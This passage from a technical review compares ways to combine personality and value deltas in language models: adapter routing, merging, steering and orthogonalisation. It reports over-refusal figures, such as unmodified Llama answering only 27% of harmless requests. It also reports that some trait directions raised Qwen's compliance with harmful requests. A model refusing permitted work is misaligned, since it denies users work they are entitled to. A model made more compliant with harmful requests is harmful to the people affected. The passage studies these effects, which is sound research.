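For traits, a model fine-tuned toward the opposite pole would probably work better as the anti-expert than the original model. The ten fine-tuned models of Sun and colleagues already form five such pairs, and subtracting one model in a pair from the other would largely cancel the short, casual manner that both learned.

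The main drawback is slower generation. On one GPU, GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to write a 20-word-piece continuation, and 0.334 seconds with a pair of experts of the same size. If each further pair adds the same amount of time, five traits would take about 1.3 seconds, roughly 14 times as long as the original model alone. Storing the experts as adapters saves memory because they can share one copy of the original weights, but each expert still needs its own pass through the network.

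Smaller experts reduce this extra time. With two GPT-2 Small models, which have 124 million weights each instead of 774 million, the time was 0.186 seconds, and toxicity fell just as far. Five small pairs would take about six times as long as the original model alone. Experts can also steer a model they weren't made from. The same GPT-2 experts cut GPT-3 Ada's chance of producing toxic text from 52% to 11%, although that model is available only through OpenAI's interface.

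### Routing between adapters

Another approach trains a set of adapters together with a router, a small component that decides how much each adapter contributes. *P-React* (Dan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses this design for the Big Five personality traits. The model was first called P-Tailor, and the figures below come from that version.

P-Tailor starts from Llama-2-7B, whose weights stay frozen, and has 16 adapters, which Dan and colleagues call experts. Each has rank 16, so together they have as many parameters as one adapter of rank 256. Each of the ten trait poles has its own learned list of numbers, and the router turns that list into 16 weights that are positive and sum to 1. At each layer, an input h then gives

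output = Wh + (α/r) × (ω₁B₁A₁h + ω₂B₂A₂h + … + ω₁₆B₁₆A₁₆h)

where ω₁ to ω₁₆ are the weights for the chosen pole. Training adjusts the adapters, the router and the ten lists together.

At first, the router gave every pole similar adapter weights. Dan and colleagues therefore added a specialization loss, which sums the inner products of the weights for every pair of poles. With four adapters, for example, two poles that both weight every adapter 0.25 have an inner product of 0.25. If one pole uses (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the inner product falls to 0.16, and it reaches zero only if the poles have no adapter in common. After training with this loss, each pole relied mainly on one adapter and used the others as support.

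The loss only controls which adapters each pole uses. It doesn't penalise two adapters for learning nearly the same matrix, so specialised routing doesn't guarantee that the trait deltas differ.

Dan and colleagues had ChatGPT score answers to a Big Five questionnaire from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages over the five traits when the model was set to each pole. A larger gap between the poles means better separation, and the largest possible gap is 4.

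| Method | High poles | Low poles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Tailor | 4.94 | 1.23 | 3.72 |
| P-Tailor without the specialization loss | 4.88 | 1.34 | 3.55 |
| A separate adapter for each pole | 4.65 | 1.36 | 3.28 |
| One adapter, pole named in the prompt | 4.76 | 1.54 | 3.22 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 4.58 | 1.47 | 3.12 |
| Llama-2 with a prompt | 2.80 | 2.87 | −0.07 |

Sharing adapters between poles helped more than pushing the poles apart. Of the 0.44-point advantage over fully separate adapters, 0.27 points remained without the specialization loss. This makes sense if all ten poles need some common skills, such as talking about oneself in the first person, which each separate adapter has to learn from a tenth of the data.

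One ablation probably isn't strong evidence for routing, even though the gap fell to −0.02 without the router. This variant weighted all the adapters equally and named the pole in the prompt. Its 16 adapters of rank 16 add up to a single adapter of rank 256, and a single adapter with prompts reached 3.22, so the drop may come from how the variant scaled or trained its adapters. If each weight was 1/16, for example, the combined adapter started out much weaker than an ordinary one.

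P-Tailor also resembles a fixed merge. Its router's weights depend only on the chosen pole, not on the conversation, so each pole has one fixed delta, a weighted sum of the 16 products. A developer could add that delta to the original weights in advance and run the model at its normal speed.

Dan and colleagues tested one pole at a time. To request several, a developer could add the lists for the chosen poles before the router turns them into weights. But the weights would still sum to 1, so five poles with different main adapters would each get about a fifth of the total. Adding the five fixed deltas instead would keep them at full strength, but that is a plain sum, with cross terms and a shared component counted five times.

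Routing can depend on the social situation as well as the trait. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trait Activation in Silicon*, train adapters that can move each trait in either direction and adjust them with a module that classifies the situation. They argue that safety training leaves role-playing models stuck in a polite assistant manner, and that existing methods fail to keep several traits coordinated when a character is under pressure. They report that their method follows a fixed profile and adapts to changing situations better than existing methods do.

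### Learning the scales

The simplest change to a plain sum is to let training choose the scales. *LoRA Soups* (2024), by Prabhakar and colleagues, takes this approach to combining skills. Their best methods concatenate adapters instead of averaging them. Concatenation puts the two B matrices side by side and stacks the two A matrices, and multiplying the results gives

[w₁B₁  w₂B₂] × [A₁ stacked on A₂] = w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

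This is the plain sum of the products, stored as one adapter with twice the rank. The adapters stay fixed, and training sets only the weights w₁ and w₂. A 32-layer model with a separate pair for each layer has 64 of these weights. After training, the sum can be added to the model's original weights, so it requires no extra computation per word.

Prabhakar and colleagues found that concatenation combined pairs of skills better than the other methods they tried, and better than training a single model on a mixture of both skills' data. They call the result for mathematics and code super-linear because the merged model could use the two skills together on new problems. They leave merging more than two skills to future work.

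An interaction between skill adapters helps when a problem needs a program to do the arithmetic, because the model must use mathematics and coding together. With traits, though, an interaction usually means that adding extraversion also changes conscientiousness. A method that does well on mathematics and code could therefore still do badly at keeping five traits independent.

Learned scales would also need examples, which for a personality profile would be replies that show all five traits together. Adding deltas was supposed to make that data unnecessary. A few dozen examples might be enough, since there are so few scales to fit. But each scale multiplies everything an adapter does in a layer, so the method can reduce a side effect only if the side effect and the trait are strongest in different layers.

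In *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a model with high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness by averaging three adapters with fixed, equal weights. On a five-point scale, extraversion fell by 0.12 instead of rising, and agreeableness fell by only 0.22. Conscientiousness, which was supposed to stay the same, fell by 1.11. They suggest that conflicting weight updates partly cancelled out.

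A shared component would explain the pattern at least as well. If each delta consists of a common part C and a trait part, the average of three is

C + (T₁ + T₂ + T₃)/3

so the common part keeps its full strength while each trait falls to a third. If C made the model less conscientious, the largest change would be one that nobody asked for, as happened here. Hoppe and colleagues call their method LoRA Soups, but they learned no weights, so their result isn't evidence against the method of Prabhakar and colleagues.

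### Profiles that were not in the training data

A method that learns from combined profiles may only reproduce the ones it has seen. *Dynamic Generation of Personalities with Large Language Models* (2024) tests this. Its method, DPG, trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to produce one adapter for a whole Big Five profile instead of adding trait adapters together. The training data are dialogues of fictional characters, which GPT-4 scored from −5 to 5 on each trait.

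The test used 64 new profiles. Openness, agreeableness and neuroticism each took the values −5, −2, 2 and 5 in every combination, while conscientiousness stayed at 3 and extraversion at 2. The error is the straight-line distance between the requested profile and the one GPT-4 found in the answers, so lower is better. These are the results with Llama-2-7B as the original model, next to those for profiles of characters from the dataset:

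| Method | Known characters | New profiles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPG | 2.86 | 3.83 | +34% |
| One ordinary adapter, profile in the prompt | 4.92 | 5.62 | +14% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 3.06 | 6.21 | +103% |
| DPG, neutral names for characters | 3.27 | 3.92 | +20% |
| GPT-4, no character information | 4.69 | 4.53 | −3% |

GPT-4's collapse on new profiles comes mostly from the test's design. The GPT-4 prompt named a character and included five of that character's old dialogues. In the new-profile test, this information could contradict the requested scores. Without it, GPT-4 did as well on new profiles as on known ones, but DPG was still more accurate on both.

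The new profiles were also more extreme than a typical character's, so some of the increase would probably have occurred even if combining traits were easy. A model that always scored 0 on the three varied traits and exactly matched the other two would have an average error of about 6.4. DPG's error was clearly lower than that, while the ordinary adapter's was only a little lower.

DPG also stayed more coherent. The share of its answers that GPT-3.5 judged coherent fell from 93% to 89%, while the ordinary adapter's share fell from 88% to 71%. This suggests that generating an adapter for each profile works better on new combinations than using one adapter for all profiles. But the test never varied all five traits, and a single distance doesn't show whether changing agreeableness also changed neuroticism.

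### Where the conflict goes

Keeping adapters separate prevents interference when different traits matter at different times. For example, if a character is careless about chores and talkative at parties, a router can use one adapter for each situation and never add the two. Routing works less well when every trait should affect every reply. All the adapters are then active together, and if the router mixes them inside the layers, their deltas can interact as they do in a merge.

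Combining outputs removes that interaction, but the experts can still pull the next word in different directions. Suppose a model has three possible next words, and an outgoing expert and a disagreeable expert change their probabilities like this:

| Next word | Original model | Outgoing expert added | Disagreeable expert added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks" | 50% | 28% | 22% | 26% |
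| "Great" | 30% | 67% | 7% | 32% |
| "Whatever" | 20% | 6% | 71% | 42% |

The outgoing expert multiplies the odds of "Great" relative to "Thanks" by four, and the disagreeable expert halves them. The disagreeable expert also multiplies the odds of "Whatever" relative to "Thanks" by eight, and the outgoing expert halves them. These effects add exactly in log-odds, but the probability of "Great" barely changes. The combined model is somewhat ruder and hardly more enthusiastic.

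If a word suited both an outgoing and a rude reply, such as the start of a boast, both experts would raise its probability and the combination would work well. It would also work over longer replies, because a model can be outgoing in one sentence and rude in the next. But a person who is both outgoing and rude may talk in ways that people with only one of those traits would not. A model can learn these ways of talking directly from examples of the combined traits, but not from combining the outputs of two single-trait experts.

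Separate adapters also keep the faults they have individually. On Qwen3.5-4B, the extraversion amplifier lowered conscientiousness on its own, so a router or output formula that uses it also introduces that side effect. An adapter can reduce general ability too. *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models* compared ways of giving Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B a personality. Fine-tuning a small number of extra parameters, as adapters do, produced the strongest traits but reduced performance on other tasks. Putting examples in the prompt produced strong traits with minimal loss.

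The 134-adapter project's mixtures of trait axes could be used to measure how much conflict comes from the weights and how much from the output. The measured effects of these mixtures differed from the additive prediction. Running the same axes as separate models and adding their logits would remove any interaction inside the layers. If the difference shrank, the weights were the problem, and a slower method that combines outputs would be worth using. If it stayed, the likely causes would be the word choices, the limits of the judge's scale and noise in the scores, and a better merge method wouldn't help.

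## Combining traits in activations instead of weights

All the methods so far need fine-tuned weights, which a developer either merges or runs side by side. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and instead adds a direction to the model's activations as it generates text, usually at one layer and at every token.

Steering is relevant to deltas because researchers can control exactly how much the trait directions overlap. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a direction at one layer is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so it is easy to make five trait directions orthogonal. Any side effects that remain after that can't come from cosine similarity between the directions.

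### Removing the overlap by construction

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) extracted Big Five directions from Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B using BIG5-CHAT, the dialogues that Sun and colleagues trained their deltas on. The five directions overlapped substantially, so the researchers compared the original directions with versions separated by five methods. The table's last column gives the largest cosine similarity between any two directions on Llama.

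| Treatment | What it does | Largest cosine left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Uses the directions as extracted | not reported |
| Soft whitening | Shrinks all the overlaps together | about 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the traits in order and removes each direction's overlap with earlier ones | about 0 |
| Selective | Removes overlap only where the cosine exceeds 0.5 | 0.466 |
| Soft projection | Removes half the overlap where the cosine exceeds 0.5 | 0.527 |
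| Hard orthonormalisation | Replaces the set with the nearest set of orthogonal directions | about 0 |

Each trait was steered separately, up and then down by the same amount, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. Each effect is the score after steering up minus the score after steering down, so the largest possible effect is 4.

With the original directions on Llama, steering openness moved openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5. After hard orthonormalisation, the figures were 2.9 and −3.0. The side effects of the other traits were also large. In this table for the hard treatment, each column is one steered trait and each row is the score it changed:

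| Change in | Steering openness | Steering conscientiousness | Steering extraversion | Steering agreeableness | Steering neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | 2.89 | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | 3.00 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.67 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | 3.25 |

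The intended effects average 3.1 points and the side effects average 2.2. With soft projection, which leaves cosines of up to 0.53, the averages are 3.0 and 2.3, so removing the remaining overlap made almost no difference.

Steering along one direction can change another trait even if the two traits' directions are orthogonal. To first order, orthogonality rules out a side effect on neuroticism only if the neuroticism direction points along the gradient of the neuroticism score. The extracted direction separates neurotic text from calm text, and it may not be the direction that changes the score most. A trait's delta could also differ in direction from the gradient of its score, which would limit how well orthogonality penalties such as OrthoReg prevent side effects between personality traits.

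Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering openness moves the model along a broader social axis. Consistent with this, eighteen of the twenty side effects in the table have the sign expected from human trait correlations, compared with eleven of twenty for the ten adapters trained on Qwen3.5-4B.

Some of this pattern may come from the judge, though. The effects of steering openness are all multiples of 1/10, those for conscientiousness and agreeableness are multiples of 1/9, and those for extraversion and neuroticism are multiples of 1/8. These fractions match the number of questions the Big Five Inventory has for each trait, so the judge seems to have scored all five traits on the answers to the steered trait's questions, with one answer per question. When openness is steered, for example, the judge would have to guess how neurotic the model is from its answers about art, and would probably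 rely on whether they sound pleasant. That would make the traits appear to move together more than they do.

Orthogonal directions also seemed to reduce fluency. It fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering openness up, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering it down. Bhandari and colleagues think the treatments removed shared components that fluent text needs. But the selective and soft treatments reduced fluency about as much as the hard one, even though they leave much of the overlap in place. The baseline scores also come from an earlier paper by the same group, so a difference between the two experiments could explain some of the drop.

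The greedy treatment did worst on Llama, where steering to raise conscientiousness and extraversion lowered both by about 3 points. The paper attributes this to the order in which the method processes the traits, but a simpler cause is likely. The method uses QR decomposition, which can return a direction with its sign flipped. At least one direction came out as the exact reverse of the original, and multiplying it by −1 would fix it.

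All of these experiments steered one trait at a time, so they measure the side effects of each direction alone and can't show whether orthogonal directions work better when a developer adds several together.

### A claim that traits are nearly independent

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They extracted ten directions from Qwen2.5-7B, one per trait pole, by comparing its average activations under prompts that encourage a trait and prompts that suppress it. They call the directions approximately orthogonal, but those for opposite poles have strongly negative cosines, and some others have positive ones. The "nervous" and "careless" directions overlap, for example, perhaps because texts about anxious people often mention lapses of attention.

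Steering Llama-3-8B with single directions worked about as well as fine-tuning an adapter for each trait. The two methods scored 9.60 and 9.61 out of 10, respectively, on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions per trait. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" directions raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

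To test independence, Feng and colleagues held the "outgoing" direction at strength 1 and varied the "compassionate" one. Extraversion moved by at most 1.2 points out of 100 at any of five neighbouring layers. The table shows the results for layer 20, along with agreeableness scores from a separate experiment in the same paper, in which they added only the "compassionate" direction.

| Strength of "compassionate" | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
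|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, "outgoing" at 1 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Agreeableness, "outgoing" at 1 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Agreeableness, "compassionate" only | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |

The first row supports the claim, since extraversion hardly depends on the strength of the other direction. The last two rows don't, because reversing "compassionate" lowered agreeableness by 19 points without the "outgoing" direction but by only about 6 with it. If the two experiments used the same questions, the "outgoing" direction interfered with the other one, cancelling most of its effect. This interference is easy to miss because it shows up in the trait that was supposed to change, and only at negative strength. At positive strengths, agreeableness is so close to 100 that an interaction would be hard to see.

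The result also covers only one pair of traits. On Llama, Bhandari and colleagues found that steering agreeableness with orthonormal directions moved extraversion by 2.44 points on a five-point scale, two thirds as much as it moved agreeableness. The two studies used different models, steering strengths and scoring, but a test of one pair near the ceiling of its scale is still weak evidence that ten directions are independent.

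Trait directions can also affect behaviour that personality tests don't cover. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen a standard set of harmful requests, and it complied with 25.3% of them without steering. The "inventive" direction raised this to 29.8% and "careless" raised it to 29.1%, while "nervous" lowered it to 21.1%.

### Fitting each direction after the earlier ones

The best published result for several Big Five traits at once comes from sequential adaptive steering, a method from Hoppe and colleagues that takes the other directions into account during extraction. Their averaged adapters failed to produce an extraverted, neurotic and disagreeable model, but the group had much more success when it steered activations toward the same profile.

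One method trains a linear classifier for each trait to tell high-trait from low-trait text by the model's activations, then uses the classifier's weights as the steering direction. It steers each trait at the layer where the two kinds of text are easiest to separate. If the classifiers are trained independently, steering along the earlier directions shifts the activations away from those the later classifiers were trained on.

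Sequential adaptive steering adds these shifts to the training data. If the extraversion direction comes first, the researchers steer the model toward extraversion at random strengths and mix these activations with unsteered ones before training the next classifier. The strength is unrelated to the label, so the part of the activations along the extraversion shift becomes noise. The new classifier does better by relying on other features, so its direction overlaps less with the earlier one.

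The results on Llama-3-8B, with trait scores from 1 to 5, were:

| Method | Extraversion (goal: up) | Neuroticism (goal: up) | Agreeableness (goal: down) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Independent directions | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential directions | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Sequential, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

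The sequential method moved the traits between three and six times as far as independent directions did, and raised perplexity by 46% instead of 173%. Scores on two tests of general ability didn't change. The choice of layer matters just as much, because the same method barely moved any trait when applied at random layers (last row).

Lowering the overlap between directions helped here, although Bhandari and colleagues found that orthogonal directions had about the same side effects as overlapping ones. They measured side effects, while Hoppe and colleagues tested whether three wanted traits appear together. Hoppe and colleagues' table doesn't give scores for conscientiousness and openness, the two traits that were supposed to stay neutral, although a chart in the paper shows little cross-trait interference. The gain may also come from training on shifted activations rather than from the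 lower cosines. Orthogonalising the independent directions afterwards, without retraining, would separate the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include this.

The method was tested in detail on only one profile. Its directions also have a fixed order, so a trait added later has to be fitted to all the earlier ones. Hoppe and colleagues also report that the more traits are active, the weaker each one has to be for the text to stay coherent. Both groups that added five deltas to Llama found a similar limit, at a total scale of about 2.

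### Which pairs of directions collapse

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran the broadest test of pairs. They extracted directions for 19 general traits from Qwen3-8B, including the Big Five, sarcasm, sycophancy and optimism, and steered with all 171 possible pairs. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, and they compared its score in the pair with its score when steered alone:

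- A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points.
- It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20.
- It is destructive if both lose more than 20.

They also labeled single traits natural if they scored at least 70 without steering and gained little from it, and steerable if they started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. Sixteen of the 19 traits were steerable on this model.

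| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

All 40 destructive pairs consist of two steerable traits. If they had been spread evenly across all trait pairs, about 12 would have included a natural trait. Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors because they stay even if the other trait disappears.

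Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. Steering barely raises a natural trait's score, so a second direction that only interferes with the first can't lower it much. The score can fall by more than 20 points only if the second direction pushes the model away from its ordinary behaviour. The result for steerable pairs is more informative, with only 35 of 120 (29%) combining cleanly.

The categories also overlap. If two traits each fall from 90 to 65, the pair meets the paper's definitions of both dominant and destructive, which include no rule for choosing between the labels. Some destructive pairs may therefore still show both traits clearly.

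Some pairs may also have collapsed because the total change was too large for the model, whatever the directions were. Zeng and colleagues added both directions at 2.5, the highest strength they used for one trait, so the total strength was twice the single-trait maximum. They didn't add a random direction of the same length as a control. Repeating the test at half strength would help, since the interaction should shrink faster than the traits do.

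### Directions that point away from each other

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, try to predict from the cosine alone whether two traits can appear together. They assume that a trait's score rises in a straight line as the activations move along its direction, as long as the move is small. They then add the first direction at full strength and the second at a strength λ. Their theorem gives two cases:

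- If the cosine is zero or positive, some λ lets both traits appear.
- If the cosine is negative, no λ does, and at least one trait must suffer.

For example, if two trait directions have length 1 and a cosine of −0.6, adding the first with weight 1 and the second with weight λ raises the first trait's score by 1 − 0.6λ and the second's by λ − 0.6. At λ = 1, both rise by only 0.4, and raising λ increases the second trait's score but lowers the first's.

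But the theorem fixes the strength of the first direction. If a developer can raise both, adding each at 2.5 gives 2.5 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 1 for both traits. The total change has a length of about 2.2, more than twice that of a single direction. Whether the traits conflict then depends on how large a change the model can take before the straight-line assumption fails or the text becomes incoherent.

Neuroticism may therefore be harder to combine with the other four traits, because its direction points away from theirs in both models that *Persona Non Grata* examined. An anxious, conscientious profile would need stronger steering than a calm, conscientious one. However, the theorem covers only whether the wanted traits appear. A positive cosine between two trait directions makes it easier to show both traits but harder to raise one without changing the other.

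### Adding more than two directions

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined up to four directions. Their traits are writing preferences, such as rhetorical questions or a formal tone. They compared four ways of combining directions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

- Orthogonalised: remove from the second direction its overlap with the first, then add both at full strength.
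- Different layers: add each direction at its own layer.
- Tuned mean: average the directions, each multiplied by its own best strength.
- Unit norm: rescale all the directions to length 1, average them and apply one strength to the result.

The first three methods do the same thing when the best layers for two traits differ, so their results differ only for pairs that share a layer. The table shows how much the average trait score fell when Subbiah and colleagues added two directions instead of one, and how coherent the text was. Both scores use a scale of 0 to 100, and they treat text with a coherence score below 75 as somewhat incoherent.

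| Method | Qwen, change in traits | Qwen, coherence | Llama, change in traits | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Orthogonalising had no consistent advantage. It kept the most trait expression on Llama, but the text was incoherent. On Qwen it was among the weaker methods for both trait expression and coherence.

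When Subbiah and colleagues combined three or four directions in summaries and emails, trait expression fell with every method. With four, most methods scored at or below zero on a scale from −2 to 2. Text from the unit-norm method stayed coherent and became more so as they added traits.

Arithmetic explains much of this for the unit-norm method. The average of four orthogonal directions of length 1 contains each at a quarter of its strength and has a length of one half. With the overall strength held constant, each added trait weakens the others, and the smaller total change leaves the text more coherent. Restoring each trait to full strength requires multiplying the average by four, which makes the change twice as long as for a single trait. Developers face the same choice between averaging weight deltas and adding them at full scale.

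Writing preferences are probably harder to steer than personality in some ways, because a rhyme or a rhetorical question appears only in parts of a text. Subbiah and colleagues found that traits affecting the whole text were the easiest to steer, and the Big Five are among those traits.

### What carries over to weights

The cross-term argument showed that orthogonal deltas can interact. Evidence from steering also shows that even a single direction, orthogonal to all the others, can change every trait.

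Steering at one layer is also simpler than adding deltas. The steering directions add exactly at that layer and interact only in later ones, whereas deltas change many layers at once and so have more places to interact. Deltas don't necessarily interfere more, though, because steering adds the same shift for every input, while a delta's contribution (BAx for an adapter) depends on the input x. Training can therefore make a delta strong where the trait matters and weak elsewhere.

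Hard orthonormalisation would be cheap to apply to deltas, but it has a flaw when a developer adds them. Suppose n deltas of length 1 all have the same cosine ρ with one another. If one orthonormalises them and adds the results at equal scales, then

sum of new deltas = (sum of original deltas) / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The new deltas have cosines of zero, but their sum points in exactly the same direction as the old one, so adding them is the same as scaling down a plain sum. For five deltas with an original cosine of 0.35, the new sum is 65% as long as the old one, and the common part still makes up 73% of its squared length. Orthonormalising all ten poles before choosing five would reduce that share to 42%. Subtracting opposite poles removes the common part completely, so it is the better treatment for deltas.

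The sequential method could also carry over to activations. A developer would train the conscientiousness delta on a model that already contains the extraversion delta at random scales, so that the two deltas work together. This would make the deltas less modular, because each new one would depend on the earlier ones and might work less well in profiles that leave them out. No published work seems to have tried this with personality deltas.

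The results on natural and steerable traits suggest a test that needs no new training, because it could use the scores that Sun and colleagues collected for their separate merged models. Unmodified chat models tend to be agreeable, conscientious and calm. If natural traits are also easier to combine in weights, profiles close to that default should follow their scales well, and careless, hostile, anxious profiles should do worst.

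The strengths, the best layers and the list of pairs that collapse don't carry over, because they all depend on the model and on how the researchers extracted the directions. A pair that collapses when someone steers Qwen3-8B at one layer may combine well as two deltas on Llama.

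## Adding deltas for values

A value delta changes what a model favours when it has to choose, while a trait delta mostly changes how it talks. The training examples for a value delta therefore differ in what they recommend as well as in tone. An outgoing model and a reserved one can give a user the same career advice in different words, but a model trained to favour achievement and one trained to favour care for family may give opposite advice to a user with a job offer abroad. If a developer adds both value deltas to one model, it can't follow both in that case, even if each works as trained. The two kinds of delta overlap, since the agreeableness adapter from Baines and colleagues also changed which requests Llama refused.

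### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Developers often aim to make an assistant helpful, honest (which includes not making things up) and harmless. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of reaching all three goals: merging separately trained models and training a single model on mixed data.

They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and sorted ten preference datasets into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. For each group they trained a full copy of the model with direct preference optimization. They then merged the five copies with twelve existing methods and one of their own. For the models trained on mixed data, they set the proportions using a rule of thumb, scores from a reward model, or Hummer, a measure of how much preference datasets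 conflict.

Eight tests of maths, knowledge, coding and conversation measured helpfulness, and 500 prompts that tend to elicit false claims measured honesty. Harmlessness had two parts: the share of harmful requests that got a safe reply (Salad-Bench) and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered (OR-Bench). The overall gain is the average percentage improvement on the three goals over the unmodified model. These are the main results, with the separate scores for Llama:

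| Method | Gain, Llama | Gain, Mistral | Honesty | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | – | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Plain sum | +2.8% | +0.6% | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 |
| TIES | +0.5% | +1.0% | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 |
| DARE | +6.2% | +0.6% | 57.0 | 91.9 | 38.8 |
| Average of the five models | +7.4% | +0.0% | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
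| DELLA | +11.0% | +0.5% | 54.7 | 91.4 | 63.3 |
| TSVM | +13.0% | +2.5% | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 |
| RESM (the new method) | +15.0% | +3.4% | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Best data mixture (Hummer) | +10.2% | +1.5% | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |

TSVM and RESM beat the best data mixture on both models, while the plain sum, TIES and DARE didn't beat it on either. The mixture's lead over these simpler merges on Llama is probably a little smaller than the table suggests, because the mixture's separate test scores average a gain of about 8.8%, not the 10.2% in the table.

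TSVM works on whole matrices instead of single weights. It splits each layer's change into a ranked list of directions (a singular value decomposition), keeps the strongest, and makes the directions from different models orthogonal before adding them. RESM builds on this by scaling each model's contribution in each layer according to the size of its outlying changes, and by choosing how many directions to keep based on the share of weights that barely changed. By default it counts any change below 0.1 as small, but fine-tuning seldom changed a weight by more than 0.002 in the models that Yu and colleagues studied. In models like those, nearly every weight would count as small, so RESM would keep the same 80% of directions in every layer instead of adapting the number to each one.

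The evidence that resolving conflicts between deltas helps is weaker than the top of the ranking suggests. TIES did worse than the plain sum on Llama and slightly better on Mistral, while DARE helped on Llama and made no difference on Mistral. The scales may matter as much as the method. Averaging five models is the same as adding their deltas at a scale of 0.2 each, so if the plain sum also weighted the deltas equally, it scored 4.6 points below averaging on Llama because of scale alone. In a second experiment, where the preference data arrived in three stages, the plain sum gained 12.5% on Llama, about as much as TIES (12.3%) and DARE (13.1%). On Mistral, none of the three beat the unmodified model.

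Most of the gain on Llama comes from fewer needless refusals. Unmodified Llama answered only 27% of the harmless requests, so it had much room to improve. Harmlessness accounts for over three quarters of RESM's total gain, even though Llama's replies to harmful requests became slightly less safe. Unmodified Mistral answered 75% of the harmless requests, which helps explain its smaller gains. Every merge also lowered Mistral's honesty score, but with 500 prompts a score has a standard error of about two points, so several of those losses may be due to chance.

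Helpfulness hardly changed on Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest that the five deltas conflict on helpfulness because most preference datasets favor helpful replies, whatever else they target. Each delta then contains its own version of helpfulness, much as every trait delta contains the style of its training replies.

### Schwartz's circle

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are a developer's list. For human values, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten and arranged them in a circle, in which neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite ones conflict. *Schwartz Value Theory* reduces the circle to two main oppositions:

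- Self-enhancement (power, achievement, hedonism) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism).
- Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) lies opposite conservation (tradition, conformity, security).

Universalism here means concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, and benevolence means concern for people close to oneself. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience both oppositions, and he lists the conflict between power and universalism as one of the near-universal ones. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

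The circle gives a stronger prediction than any from the Big Five, because it specifies which values should reinforce each other and which should cancel. If ten value deltas of length 1 were spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours would be 36 degrees apart, and the sum of two neighbours would have a length of 1.9. Two opposite deltas would add up to zero, as would all ten.

### Adapters for single values

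Researchers have trained deltas for separate values, but no published work seems to report whether the similarities between these deltas follow the circle. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) fine-tuned an adapter for each of ten values in three models with seven or eight billion weights. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) trained an adapter for each of the 19 refined values on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added the adapters in pairs.

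They wanted to give advice that fits a person's priorities. They wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values from different parts of the circle conflict, such as a festival planner choosing between holding an exciting water-sports show and protecting a recovering seagrass bed. Each adapter was trained on about 137 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer expressed the adapter's value and the rejected one didn't. For each new question, they applied the adapters for the two relevant values that mattered most to the user. To represent users, they took 152 real value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans.

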